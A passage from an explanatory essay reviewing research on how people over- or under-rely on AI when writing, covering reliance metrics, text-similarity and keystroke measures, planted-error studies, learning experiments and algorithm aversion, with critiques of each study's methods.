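Helping the person in the table requires knowing whether they should follow the AI more often or choose better when to follow it. They got 66 answers right, fewer than the AI's 75, which suggests that they relied on it too little. But they also ended up with the AI's wrong answer in most of the cases where it was wrong, which the older scoring counts as over-reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed this contradiction in published experiments and proposed a measure that avoids it.

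They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. Here it is 18 out of 45, or 40%. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and uses that information as well as possible. If the information always showed who was right, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 30 of the 45 disagreements and get 90 answers right. In that case, the person relies on the AI too little and gets 24 fewer answers right than the ideal decision-maker.

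To explain the missing 24, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI 18 times, as the person did, but can choose the best 18 cases. This decision-maker would get 78 answers right.

Reliance loss = 90 − 78 = 12

Discrimination loss = 78 − 66 = 12

Half the loss comes from following the AI too rarely and half from following it in the wrong cases. This split is roughly the distinction between calibration and resolution, but applies to people's actions rather than their confidence. Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by 15, the gap between the ideal score and the AI's score, to put different experiments on the same scale. Real information seldom shows for certain who is right, so 90 is an upper limit. Guo and colleagues used this kind of upper limit in their main analyses and checked their conclusions against a more cautious estimate.

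The measure weights each mistake by the points it loses. If the person and the AI are equally likely to be right about a case, it makes no difference which one the person follows.

The method changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it somewhat too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more, so telling them to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

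### Why these measures don't suit an essay

Both methods, like the older scoring, require a right answer, and the employee's email doesn't have one. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) points out that academic writing also has no single recommendation to accept or reject.

The methods also require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The employee could write the whole email before looking at the AI's draft, but then the AI would not save them any writing. Such an experiment would test how people take advice and would provide little evidence about delegation.

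People can also use only part of a draft. The employee might keep the AI's opening sentence, delete the discount it offered, and reword its explanation of the delay. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that people can accept or reject a language model's output at the level of words, sentences or topics. In a long conversation, an early suggestion may also affect how someone frames the whole piece, even if none of its wording survives.

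Finally, writers have aims other than quality, such as sounding like themselves. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who relied heavily on a language model were about as satisfied with their essays as people who worked without one. But the heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by whether people achieve their aims, so they would call it over-reliance when someone relies on a model and doesn't get the outcome they wanted. This takes account of people's aims, but it includes failures that reliance didn't cause. For example, if a client was going to leave whatever an employee wrote, the employee didn't lose the client by using an AI draft. Ibrahim and colleagues' definition of under-reliance avoids this problem because it applies only where relying on the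 model would have brought success. A definition of over-reliance needs a similar comparison with what would have happened if the person had relied on the AI less.

Since that comparison is hard to make, researchers usually measure something easier and argue from it.

### Text similarity

One substitute is to measure how closely the final text resembles what the AI wrote. Jaccard similarity does this with single words:

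Jaccard similarity = number of different words in both texts ÷ number of different words in either text

Suppose the AI suggests "We are sorry that the project is late" and the employee writes "I am sorry the project is running late." The sentences share five of their eleven different words (*sorry*, *the*, *project*, *is* and *late*), so the similarity is 5 ÷ 11, or 0.45. If the employee had instead written "Please accept our apologies for missing your deadline", the similarity would be 0, although the message is the same. The employee might well have written their first sentence without any help, because there are a limited number of ways to say that a project is late.

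The score also depends on length. An employee who pastes a draft with 100 distinct words, unchanged, into a report with 400 distinct words in total scores only 0.25.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing sequences of words, which are less likely to match by chance. *Authorship Drift* (2026) measures how many of the AI's three-word sequences reappear in a person's essay. In the example, only one in six does ("the project is"). The paper also measures similarity in meaning to catch rephrasing. But people who answer the same question often make similar points, so researchers still need to know how similar the texts would have been without the AI.

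*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) included such a baseline. In the study, 47 people read "After Twenty Years", a short story by O. Henry in which a man waits to meet an old friend who has become a policeman. Each person did two writing tasks, one with an AI text beside the editor and one without. The first task was to judge whether the man was wise to wait, and its AI text was a complete answer. The second was to rewrite the ending from the policeman's point of view, and its AI text was a five-point outline. The researchers compared every response with the AI text for its task, including responses from people who hadn't seen that text.

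| Jaccard similarity to the AI text | Hadn't seen it | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Judging the decision (full answer) | 0.104 | 0.128 |
| Rewriting the ending (outline) | 0.082 | 0.087 |

Seeing the AI text raised word overlap only slightly. Most of the 0.108 overlap would have been there anyway, because everybody was writing about the same story. Sentence structure and sentiment also moved closer to the AI's. Similarity in meaning rose, but not by enough to rule out chance.

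Welzel and Vincent ran many exploratory tests without choosing a main one beforehand, and the overall result for word overlap was at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050). The increase was clear with the full answer, but the increase with the outline could easily be chance. The form of help varied together with the task, so the difference between the two increases may have come from either. An outline also contains fewer phrases to borrow. The researchers excluded seven other people for using outside AI tools, and these people may have been among those most inclined to hand over the writing.

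Word overlap can miss much of the AI use that people report. Of the 47, 37 said they had used the AI text, 22 of them with the outline and 15 with the full answer. The outline left hardly any trace in people's wording, yet more people reported using it. Most of those who used either form said it had given them direction, and far fewer mentioned wording.

Welzel and Vincent say they measured "adoption", the presence of AI material in a person's text, and they reserve "over-reliance" for cases where someone has shown that adoption does harm. They consider adoption a concern when writers don't realise how much the AI has shaped their text, when it defeats the purpose of the task (as in an exam meant to test a student's own reasoning), or when the text misrepresents what the writer thinks. A similarity score can't establish any of these, because a score of 0.9 could come from a student who cheated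 or from an employee who used AI to write a routine notice.

They also built an editor that shows writers the scores as they work. Writers paste in any AI text they have consulted, and bars at the side show how closely their draft matches it. Four students tried the editor while thinking aloud. One worked to bring the bars down, but another concluded that there was room to use more of the AI's suggestion. Four people are too few to show whether the editor improves writers' decisions. People could also learn to swap words until the bars drop, lowering their adoption score without thinking further about the content.

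### Planted errors

A researcher can also put a mistake into the AI's draft and check whether it remains in the final text. This gives one part of the text a known right answer. Colombatto and colleagues did something similar when they removed a step from GPT-4's advice on planning events.

According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with a reply drafted by AI, and planted errors in four of the drafts. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, as epocrates reports in *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with an error adequately. Medical Economics adds that all but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the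 drafts safe.

This is better evidence of over-reliance than text similarity, because no doctor would want to send a patient wrong information. But the size of the problem depends on what doctors would have written without a draft. Some of the errors were omissions, and a hurried doctor can also forget a warning when writing alone. A missed error also doesn't show why the doctor missed it. The doctor may not have read the draft, or may have read it carefully but not known the relevant fact.

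The test works for planted factual errors and omissions but not for tone, because whether an apology is too submissive is a matter of judgment. Four faulty drafts in 18 is also probably a higher rate than people would see with a good current model. Someone who checks little because errors are rare may be acting sensibly in ordinary use but still do badly in the experiment.

### Keystroke and prompt logs

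Readers can't tell from a finished text how it was written, including whether the writer began it before asking AI for help. In a small study of essay writing, *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), six of the eight people with unlimited access to a language model began their essays themselves and asked for help later.

Keystroke logs record every insertion and deletion, so they can show how much AI text writers keep. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) analysed 1,447 sessions in which people wrote stories and essays with short suggestions from GPT-3, a model from 2020. Writers kept about 93% of the characters from GPT-3 and about 90% of those they typed themselves, so the high retention of AI text does not by itself show uncritical acceptance. They had also chosen which suggestions to insert, so they had already rejected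 the ones they didn't want.

Davalos and Zhang then tested whether a program could recognise wholesale delegation from the timing and size of insertions. They had no recordings of people pasting in an entire AI text and touching it up, so they simulated 400 such sessions. The program identified nearly all of them and wrongly flagged one of the 1,447 real sessions. It was much worse at distinguishing people who made ordinary use of the AI from people who hardly used it.

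The near-perfect result is partly due to the simulation, because the researchers defined delegation as one to three huge insertions followed by light editing, and then looked for huge insertions. A program that looks only at timing would miss someone who retypes the AI's text at a normal pace, and it might flag someone who pastes in a draft they wrote in another program. Davalos and Zhang therefore say that a flag should start a conversation with a student and never count as proof of misconduct. Even a correct flag shows only where the text came from, and an employee who pasted in a complete draft might have spent twenty minutes checking that every sentence was right.

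Researchers can learn more about the thinking that people hand over from prompt logs. In *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing*, Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues (2026) asked 97 university students to read two opposing texts and combine them in an essay, with a ChatGPT-based assistant available. They then grouped the students once by how much they offloaded and once by what they offloaded, both times accounting for what students already knew about the subject.

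The first grouping was based on the number of prompts each student sent. Students who sent more prompts tended to write less of the essay themselves. The seven heaviest users averaged 25 prompts and wrote 2% of their sentences. A sentence counted as the AI's if five-word sequences matching the AI's output made up most of it.

For the second grouping, the researchers classified all 564 prompts. A prompt was active if the student directed the work ("Move last paragraph to the beginning") and passive if the student left it to the AI ("Write me a 300-word synthesis"). It was local if it concerned a word, sentence or paragraph, and global if it concerned a whole text. This produced five groups of students, one of which had not used the assistant.

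| Group | Students | Prompts each | Active prompts | Essay in own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | 17 | 2.9 | 81% | 91% |
| Full offloading | 41 | 5.5 | 4% | 61% |
| Comprehension offloading | 15 | 8.9 | 12% | 58% |
| Strategic offloading | 12 | 12.9 | 36% | 24% |
| No AI | 12 | 0 | – | 100% |

The clarifying group mostly asked what words and concepts meant, while the comprehension group had the AI summarise the texts and find information in them. The difference between the strategic and full offloaders matters most for measurement. Strategic offloaders sent over twice as many prompts and wrote far less of their essays themselves, so by either measure they relied on the AI more. But they directed more of the work, telling the AI how to arrange the essay and what to write, whereas full offloaders handed over whole steps with hardly any instructions. A limit on the number of prompts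 would have restricted the strategic offloaders most.

The label "strategic" may be generous, since nearly two thirds of that group's prompts were still passive. The groups are small. Agreement between the researcher who classified the prompts and a set of AI classifiers was only moderate to good, with a kappa of 0.64 for active or passive and 0.61 for local or global (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Poquet and colleagues didn't test what the students learned, so the study doesn't show whether they learned more by directing the AI than by handing the work over. The prompts also don't show how hard students thought about the AI's answers.

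### Asking the writer

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask writers directly about their thinking when they use AI. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) presents a scale that distinguishes ways of relying on AI by who controls the ideas and how critically the writer evaluates the output. One set of questions covers using AI for a deliberate purpose and checking the results, while another covers handing over whole writing tasks with little oversight. Two students who use AI equally often could therefore get quite different scores.

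Questionnaires record only what people notice and are willing to admit. A student may sincerely but wrongly claim to evaluate AI output critically, as the doctors might have done before they sent the faulty replies. Students may also expect trouble if they admit to handing over whole essays. Questionnaires are more convincing when researchers can compare the answers with a log or a text. *Authorship Drift*, for example, compares how much of an essay people feel they wrote with how much of it overlaps with the AI's words.

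But only the writer can say what the writing was for. Researchers would do best to ask before the work starts, because someone who has just sent an AI's draft may decide that they only ever wanted to save time. Researchers could then randomly assign writers to use AI or work alone, and compare how far each group achieved its aims. This would show whether using AI helped those writers on average, but not which of them relied on it too much, because each person would have written in only one of the two ways.

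## Do writers rely on AI too much?

An employee who has AI write an email will think less about it than one who writes it alone, and will probably remember less of it. This is part of handing over a task, and it becomes over-reliance only if the employee loses something they wanted, such as a correct email or practice at writing one. Some experiments have found such losses by comparing people who had AI with similar people who didn't. Others found only that people with AI did less work, but people often cite those results as evidence of harm.

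### When AI makes the work worse

The best-known case of AI making professional work worse comes from a trial with GPT-4, which later models have long surpassed. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group to work with or without the model. The "frontier" is the boundary of what AI can do, and they call it jagged because AI may fail at one task and succeed at another that people find equally hard.

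On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, such as proposing a new shoe and writing its press release, consultants who used it finished about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and got much higher grades than those who didn't. Other consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

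This is over-reliance in the full sense, because the consultants wanted the right answer and similar people did better without AI. But the researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The result shows that skilled people can fail to notice when a task is beyond AI's ability, but it doesn't show how often they meet such tasks. Graders also preferred the way consultants with AI argued for their recommendations, even when the recommendations were wrong, so a manager reading them might have missed the errors too.

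The boundary has since moved a long way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and judged the results without knowing whether a human or a model had produced them. In 2025, they rated the best model's work at least as good as a human expert's on just under half of the tasks, and models have improved greatly since then.

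As models improve, people can also produce worse work by relying on them too little. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone. Most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's language models. If the model is the better writer, an employee who rewrites its whole draft may make it worse.

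### Thinking less at work

Much of the evidence that AI makes people think less at work is self-reported. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used AI at work. The workers chose their own tools, so the results aren't specific to one model. For each use, they said whether they had thought critically and rated whether activities such as analysing and evaluating had taken more or less effort than they would have without AI.

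Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Workers generally said that AI reduced the effort of thinking, but those with more confidence in themselves tended to report more effort, especially in evaluating and applying its output.

A self-report can't show how much thinking someone did. Lee and colleagues recognise that people find it hard to observe their own critical thinking, so they asked about visible signs of it, such as checking a source. They first gave examples, such as checking the tone of an AI-generated email. The examples made the questions clearer, but they may also have led people to count checking the AI's output as critical thinking and to overlook the thinking they do when they write by themselves. The ratings of effort also depend on people imagining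 the same task without AI, and developers in METR's study got a similar comparison badly wrong.

The link between confidence and thinking is also only a correlation. Suppose an employee uses AI to confirm a meeting and to apologise to an angry client. They trust it with the confirmation, which needs little thought, but not with the apology, which needs a lot. Trust then goes with less thinking, even though the employee has given each email the attention it deserves. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of task and for several differences between workers, but such adjustments can't capture everything that makes one email need more thought than another. Thinking could also affect confidence, since people who check an answer and find mistakes may trust the AI less.

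Workers also described spending less effort on producing material and more on checking it and adapting it to their needs. The reasons they gave for not thinking critically included lack of time and not knowing enough about a subject to improve the AI's answer.

Lee and colleagues use "overreliance" in the older sense of accepting incorrect recommendations. By that definition, an employee who settles for a correct but mediocre email draft has shown a lack of critical thinking but hasn't over-relied on AI. Judged by the employee's own aims, however, it is overreliance if they wanted a better email and could have written one with an amount of effort they were willing to make. The survey can't show how often that happened, because the researchers asked about thinking and effort and didn't compare the finished work with what people would have produced alone.

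### "Metacognitive laziness"

Students are an easier case, since essay assignments are usually meant to teach them something. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), 117 university students wrote an essay with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a checklist tool, or with no extra help. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), ChatGPT improved the essays' scores. But the researchers detected no difference in how much students learned, whether they could apply what they learned elsewhere, or how motivated they were.

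The researchers also recorded what students did as they worked. Students with ChatGPT showed fewer signs of metacognition, such as evaluating their work and orienting themselves to the task, than those with the expert or the checklist. The researchers suggested that this might be metacognitive laziness, meaning that learners depend on AI to plan and monitor their work and do less of this themselves.

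The recordings can show that students evaluated their work less often in ways that left a trace, but "laziness" is only one possible explanation. A student who considers ChatGPT's suggestion and rejects it may not click on anything, so the recordings could miss that judgement. A student whose essay is already good also has less to fix. Establishing dependence would take longer than one experiment, and the researchers themselves wrote of "potential" laziness.

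Later papers have described the experiment less carefully. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites it as an indication that frequent use of AI can foster laziness, although the researchers assigned students different types of help, not different frequencies of use. The paper also cites the experiment when arguing that offloading can stunt motivation, although the researchers detected no difference in motivation.

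The experiment also doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed learning. Students with ChatGPT handed in better essays, and the researchers found no clear difference in how much the groups learned. But with about 29 students in each group, they could reliably detect only differences of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation or more, so ChatGPT may have helped or harmed learning by less than that. The experiment does support Koch's point that a better essay needn't mean its writer knows more.

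### Measuring brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, has had far more attention, though its experiment had fewer than half as many participants. The researchers asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). Eighteen used ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. Eighteen of the 54 returned for a fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had written unaided used it.

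Kosmyna and colleagues report that connectivity, a measure of how activity in different parts of the brain is related, was strongest in people who wrote unaided and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. Margondai and colleagues add that in the first session, 83% of the ChatGPT users couldn't quote accurately from the essay they had just written. ChatGPT users who wrote without it in the fourth session still showed weaker connectivity. Kosmyna and colleagues call this lasting effect "cognitive debt" and conclude that learning skills are likely to decline.

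Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise several objections to Kosmyna and colleagues' study. They calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants. Kosmyna's team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how they allowed for that number, which makes chance findings likely. They also counted a connection as "significant" when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of these connections didn't necessarily have less brain activity. And the paper gives opposite directions on different pages for one result about quoting in the fourth session. A second published critique, by Kohrs and colleagues, documents problems with the analysis.

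The memory results don't fit well with the idea of a debt that grows with the amount of help. Stanković and colleagues point out that people with a search engine could quote from their essays about as well as people with no tool. They also find no strong evidence that using ChatGPT made people perform worse. Kosmyna and colleagues write in their abstract that the ChatGPT group did worse at every level, including scoring, but they report in their summary that human teachers and an AI judge gave high scores to the essays that former ChatGPT users wrote without it.

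The failure to quote is probably real, but it is unsurprising, because people remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted in, and by the third session the ChatGPT users were mostly copying and pasting. If the employee can't recall the wording of an email that AI wrote, it would be odd to say that their memory has suffered, since they did less of the writing. Not remembering could still matter if the client calls to ask what a sentence meant.

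### Learning with AI and taking the test without it

Better evidence comes from experiments that let some people learn with AI and then test everyone without it, but their results conflict. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, AI help with mathematics and reading improved performance while people had it but lowered it afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

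These losses are over-reliance for anyone who was trying to learn, because random assignment shows how similar people did without the AI. But none of the tasks was a piece of writing, and the experiment closest to ordinary essay writing found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. A random half could use AI, mostly ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and about two thirds of them did. Everyone then took a test, and a week later they took another and wrote a second essay on the topic, all without help.

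Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. After a week the gap was 3.9 points, and the essays they wrote without AI were marked slightly higher, by 0.24 standard deviations, but both of these differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 7.2-point gain may be inflated because some students broke the rules during the first test, more of them in the AI group. Excluding those who admitted it cuts the gain almost in half. Contractor and Reyes found no rule-breaking in the second session.

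They then grouped the students who had used ChatGPT by what each student had asked it to do. The table shows how many standard deviations each group was above or below the students without AI.

| Use of ChatGPT | First test | First essay (AI allowed) | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it, mainly for explanations | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
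| Had it do the work | 0.29 | 1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best essays but showed no benefit from it a week later. This is weak evidence of over-reliance because the group included only about six students, or 9% of the ChatGPT users. They had also chosen to work that way and may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

Other research makes it hard to know how much it matters how people use AI. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards using AI as a tutor or working more actively, and later test scores rose in four of them. In one of the other two, by Franco and colleagues, students who copied and pasted heavily did worse than students without AI. But when the researchers persuaded students to paste in fewer questions, exam scores didn't improve. Heavy copying may be partly a sign of a student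 who would have done badly anyway.

Time may explain some of the conflict. Nearly all of Contractor and Reyes's students used most of their 35 minutes, including those with AI, who spent slightly more of the session reading and searching and slightly less writing. In ordinary coursework, many students would use AI to finish sooner. A study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes cite, found that AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students did equally well in exams. The losses were concentrated among those who finished fastest. If that pattern is causal, these students did worse because they studied less, which AI made possible.

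Contractor and Reyes also asked students to guess how AI affected their scores on the second test. The measured effect was a gain of 3.9 points. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3.0 points on average, while those who had worked without it thought it would have gained them 25.5, over six times the measured effect. People who have never tried learning with AI may therefore expect far too much from it. Although the average guess among students who had been allowed AI was close, individual students may still have misjudged how much it helped them.

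### What happened to the consultants' creativity?

A person can learn nothing from AI and still write as well as before. To show that AI damages a skill, researchers need to test people's unaided work before and after a period of using AI, and compare them with people who didn't use it. One widely cited field experiment did not run a test like this, though it has a reputation for having done so.

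*How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 250 employees of a technology consulting firm in China. In August 2023, the researchers gave a random half of them ChatGPT accounts for about a week. Supervisors who didn't know about the experiment then rated how creative each employee had been that week. The average rating was 4.14 out of 5 for employees with ChatGPT and 3.05 for the rest. Outside raters also judged employees' written suggestions for protecting privacy at work and rated the ChatGPT group's suggestions somewhat more novel.

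*The Metacognitive Paradox of AI-Assisted Creativity* (2026) describes Sun and colleagues' experiment as a study of 656 employees of an education company, whose creativity fell when they lost access to AI, with the largest drop among those with weaker metacognition. The original paper reports no such sample. Sun and colleagues never tested employees' creativity after taking ChatGPT away, and they list the long-term effects of using it as a question for future research.

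They did find that metacognition mattered during the week itself. Employees rated their metacognition, meaning how often they planned their work, tracked whether their approach was succeeding and changed it if not. They also rated their "cognitive job resources", which include access to useful information and the freedom to switch tasks or take a mental break. Among employees who scored one standard deviation above average on metacognition, ChatGPT raised these resources by about one point out of five. Among those one standard deviation below, it raised them by 0.26 points, which could have been chance.

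Sun and colleagues conclude that people need good metacognitive strategies to benefit from AI. Their evidence is suggestive, but employees rated both in the same survey, after the week with ChatGPT, and someone who felt on top of their work might have rated both highly. The "low" scorers, at one standard deviation below average, still scored about 3.5 out of 5. Supervisors rated whatever employees produced, so some of the extra creativity may have been ChatGPT's. A firm that wants good ideas may not mind, but the ratings don't show that the employees themselves became more creative.

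### Spell-checkers and people who don't look back

Metacognition may determine who is harmed by a tool as well as who benefits from it. Wei and Nishimoto (2026), in *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this with spelling, which is easy to mark. They asked 88 native English speakers to listen to 50 sentences and type the missing word in each. The computer then underlined the mistakes in red, and people could click on any of them to see the correct spelling. Then they took the same test again. Participants could not use spell-checkers at any point in the study, but about half said they used one in daily life.

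Wei and Nishimoto counted people as having high awareness if they looked up and then corrected more than about half of their mistakes. The table gives the average number of errors on the second test.

| | Uses spell-checkers | Doesn't use them |
|---|---|---|
| High awareness | 1.70 | 1.04 |
| Low awareness | 7.74 | 3.00 |

Among people with low awareness, those who used spell-checkers made over twice as many errors as those who didn't, but there was no detectable difference among people with high awareness. Wei and Nishimoto suggest that some people accept a spell-checker's corrections without thinking, and so never learn the words.

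People who spell badly have more reason to use a spell-checker, and Wei and Nishimoto accept that this could explain their result. They argue that the first test lets them adjust for people's initial ability, but they didn't do so when they compared the four groups. The evidence that the tool's effect depends on awareness is also borderline (p = 0.050).

The measure of awareness is also flawed. Both it and the outcome count corrections on the second test, so people with low awareness were bound to look worse. The computer had already underlined the mistakes, so the measure doesn't show whether people noticed them on their own. People in the low group clicked on only 19% of their mistakes, compared with 98% in the high group, and some of them may just have wanted to finish. The title's "double-edged sword" also overstates the benefit, because people with high awareness who used spell-checkers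 did no better than those who didn't.

### Tools that leave skills intact

People have long worried that tools would weaken the mind, but studies of older tools are mostly reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The review is weaker evidence than the classroom studies because it shows a correlation, and people whose minds are failing may well stop using computers.

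A colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues also found signs of harm. Doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study included only 19 doctors, whose results on other measures didn't clearly decline. If the fall is real, experienced doctors lost a skill they already had, which is more worrying than students failing to gain one.

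Using AI to write may affect skills differently from using a calculator for arithmetic. Margondai and colleagues point out that earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while a language model can take over composing. They think AI might erode skills for this reason, but regard this as a hypothesis with little support so far. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that poor results right after a short period of AI help don't establish a lasting loss of skill. It cites a study by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with AI, then showed no detectable improvement or decline when working without it.

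Several experiments have found that people improve after using AI. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with those of 14 other studies that gave people AI while they learned and then tested them without it. On average, the people who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher. Many of those studies used specially designed tutors, so the average is weaker evidence about people who ask an ordinary chatbot for a draft. But Contractor and Reyes's own students used an ordinary chatbot, and a week later they wrote more clearly and used evidence better than students who had not been given it. They may have learned this from ChatGPT's examples, or they may just have understood the topic better.

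Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers worked with an AI drafting assistant and later without it. Senior lawyers did better unaided than they would have if they had never used the assistant, but junior lawyers did not. One possible reason is that a lawyer needs experience drafting patents to see what the AI did differently and why it works.

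## Why do writers keep work that AI could do?

Writers can also go wrong by using AI too little. Suppose two colleagues, Carla and David, each write an email to a client themselves when an AI would have written a better one in half the time. Carla does this because she thinks the AI would write it badly. David knows the AI would do well, but he has dealt with this client for ten years and wants to apologise in his own words. If they saw the AI's version afterwards, Carla would wish she had used it, but David wouldn't.

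Carla is under-relying on AI because using it would have served her aims better, but David isn't, because writing the email himself is one of his aims. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from records of how often people decline AI, and asking people may not help much. Someone who has never tried AI on a difficult email may sincerely say they want to keep the personal touch when their main reason is that they think AI would write it badly.

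### Overrating oneself

Carla may think too highly of her own writing. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied this kind of mistake with logic questions. In the study, 249 people answered each question, looked at an AI's advice, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers arranged for the advice to be right on four of the first six questions. People then estimated how many of their six final answers were right.

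| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the end | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched when they disagreed with the AI | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |

Someone who followed the AI every time would have scored 67%, so the people who overestimated themselves scored much lower than they could have because they ignored it. People who were weak at the task overestimated themselves most often. Of the 63 lowest scorers, 46 thought they had done better than they had, compared with 7 of the 63 highest scorers.

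He et al. conclude that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance. But under-reliance may also make people count as having overestimated themselves, because they estimated their scores after seeing the advice. If two people both expect to get four questions right, and one ignores good advice and gets only two, that person counts as having overestimated.

The researchers also gave some people four practice questions and explained their mistakes. Those who had overestimated themselves then judged their scores more accurately, but they switched to the AI's answer in 36% of disagreements, up from 31%, and that increase could be chance. If overconfidence had been the main reason they ignored the AI, correcting it should have had a larger effect, though this group had only 50 people. In Gilbert, Benett and O'Brien's quizzes, overconfident people were the most likely to ask ChatGPT for help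 too rarely, which is consistent with He and colleagues' main result.

### Losing faith after a mistake

Carla may also have seen an AI make a bad mistake. In research on forecasting tools, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. Psychologists call reluctance to use algorithms "algorithm aversion". *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that people may want perfect predictions and have little tolerance for an algorithm's errors, and that aversion is stronger for subjective or emotional tasks, which would include apologising to a client. He and colleagues also cite experiments that found "algorithm appreciation", in which an algorithm's advice influenced people more than a person's did.

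Much of this research used tools that gave a number or a choice between two options. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar reaction to generative AI. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, deliberately including one, three or five failures. People then bid to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it drew the diagram they needed. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

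A tool that fails more often is worth less, so lower bids after more errors don't necessarily show aversion. If people had taken the success rates they saw at face value and cared only about the money, they would have valued the tool at 45, 35 and 25 cents, and their bids would have fallen by 20 cents between one failure and five. Their bids fell by only 6 cents. People seem to have undervalued the tool most when it worked well, which is hard to explain as an overreaction to errors. They had to instruct the tool themselves, so they may have doubted their ability to write a good prompt.

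Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones. The bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment didn't compare the AI with a human helper, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven a person more readily.

### How much evidence is there from writing?

There is very little direct evidence that writers under-rely on AI. Such evidence would have to show that writers who went without AI would have achieved their own aims better with it. In the closest study, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch's work on event planning, people who declined GPT-4's advice wrote much less complete plans than people who took it. But a plan for a camping trip is more like a checklist than an essay, and because people chose whether to take the advice, other differences between the two groups may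 explain the result.

The results from He and colleagues and from Anthis and colleagues therefore show that people can misjudge themselves or an AI in ways that might also affect writers, but not how often writers make Carla's mistake.

### What writers would pay for help

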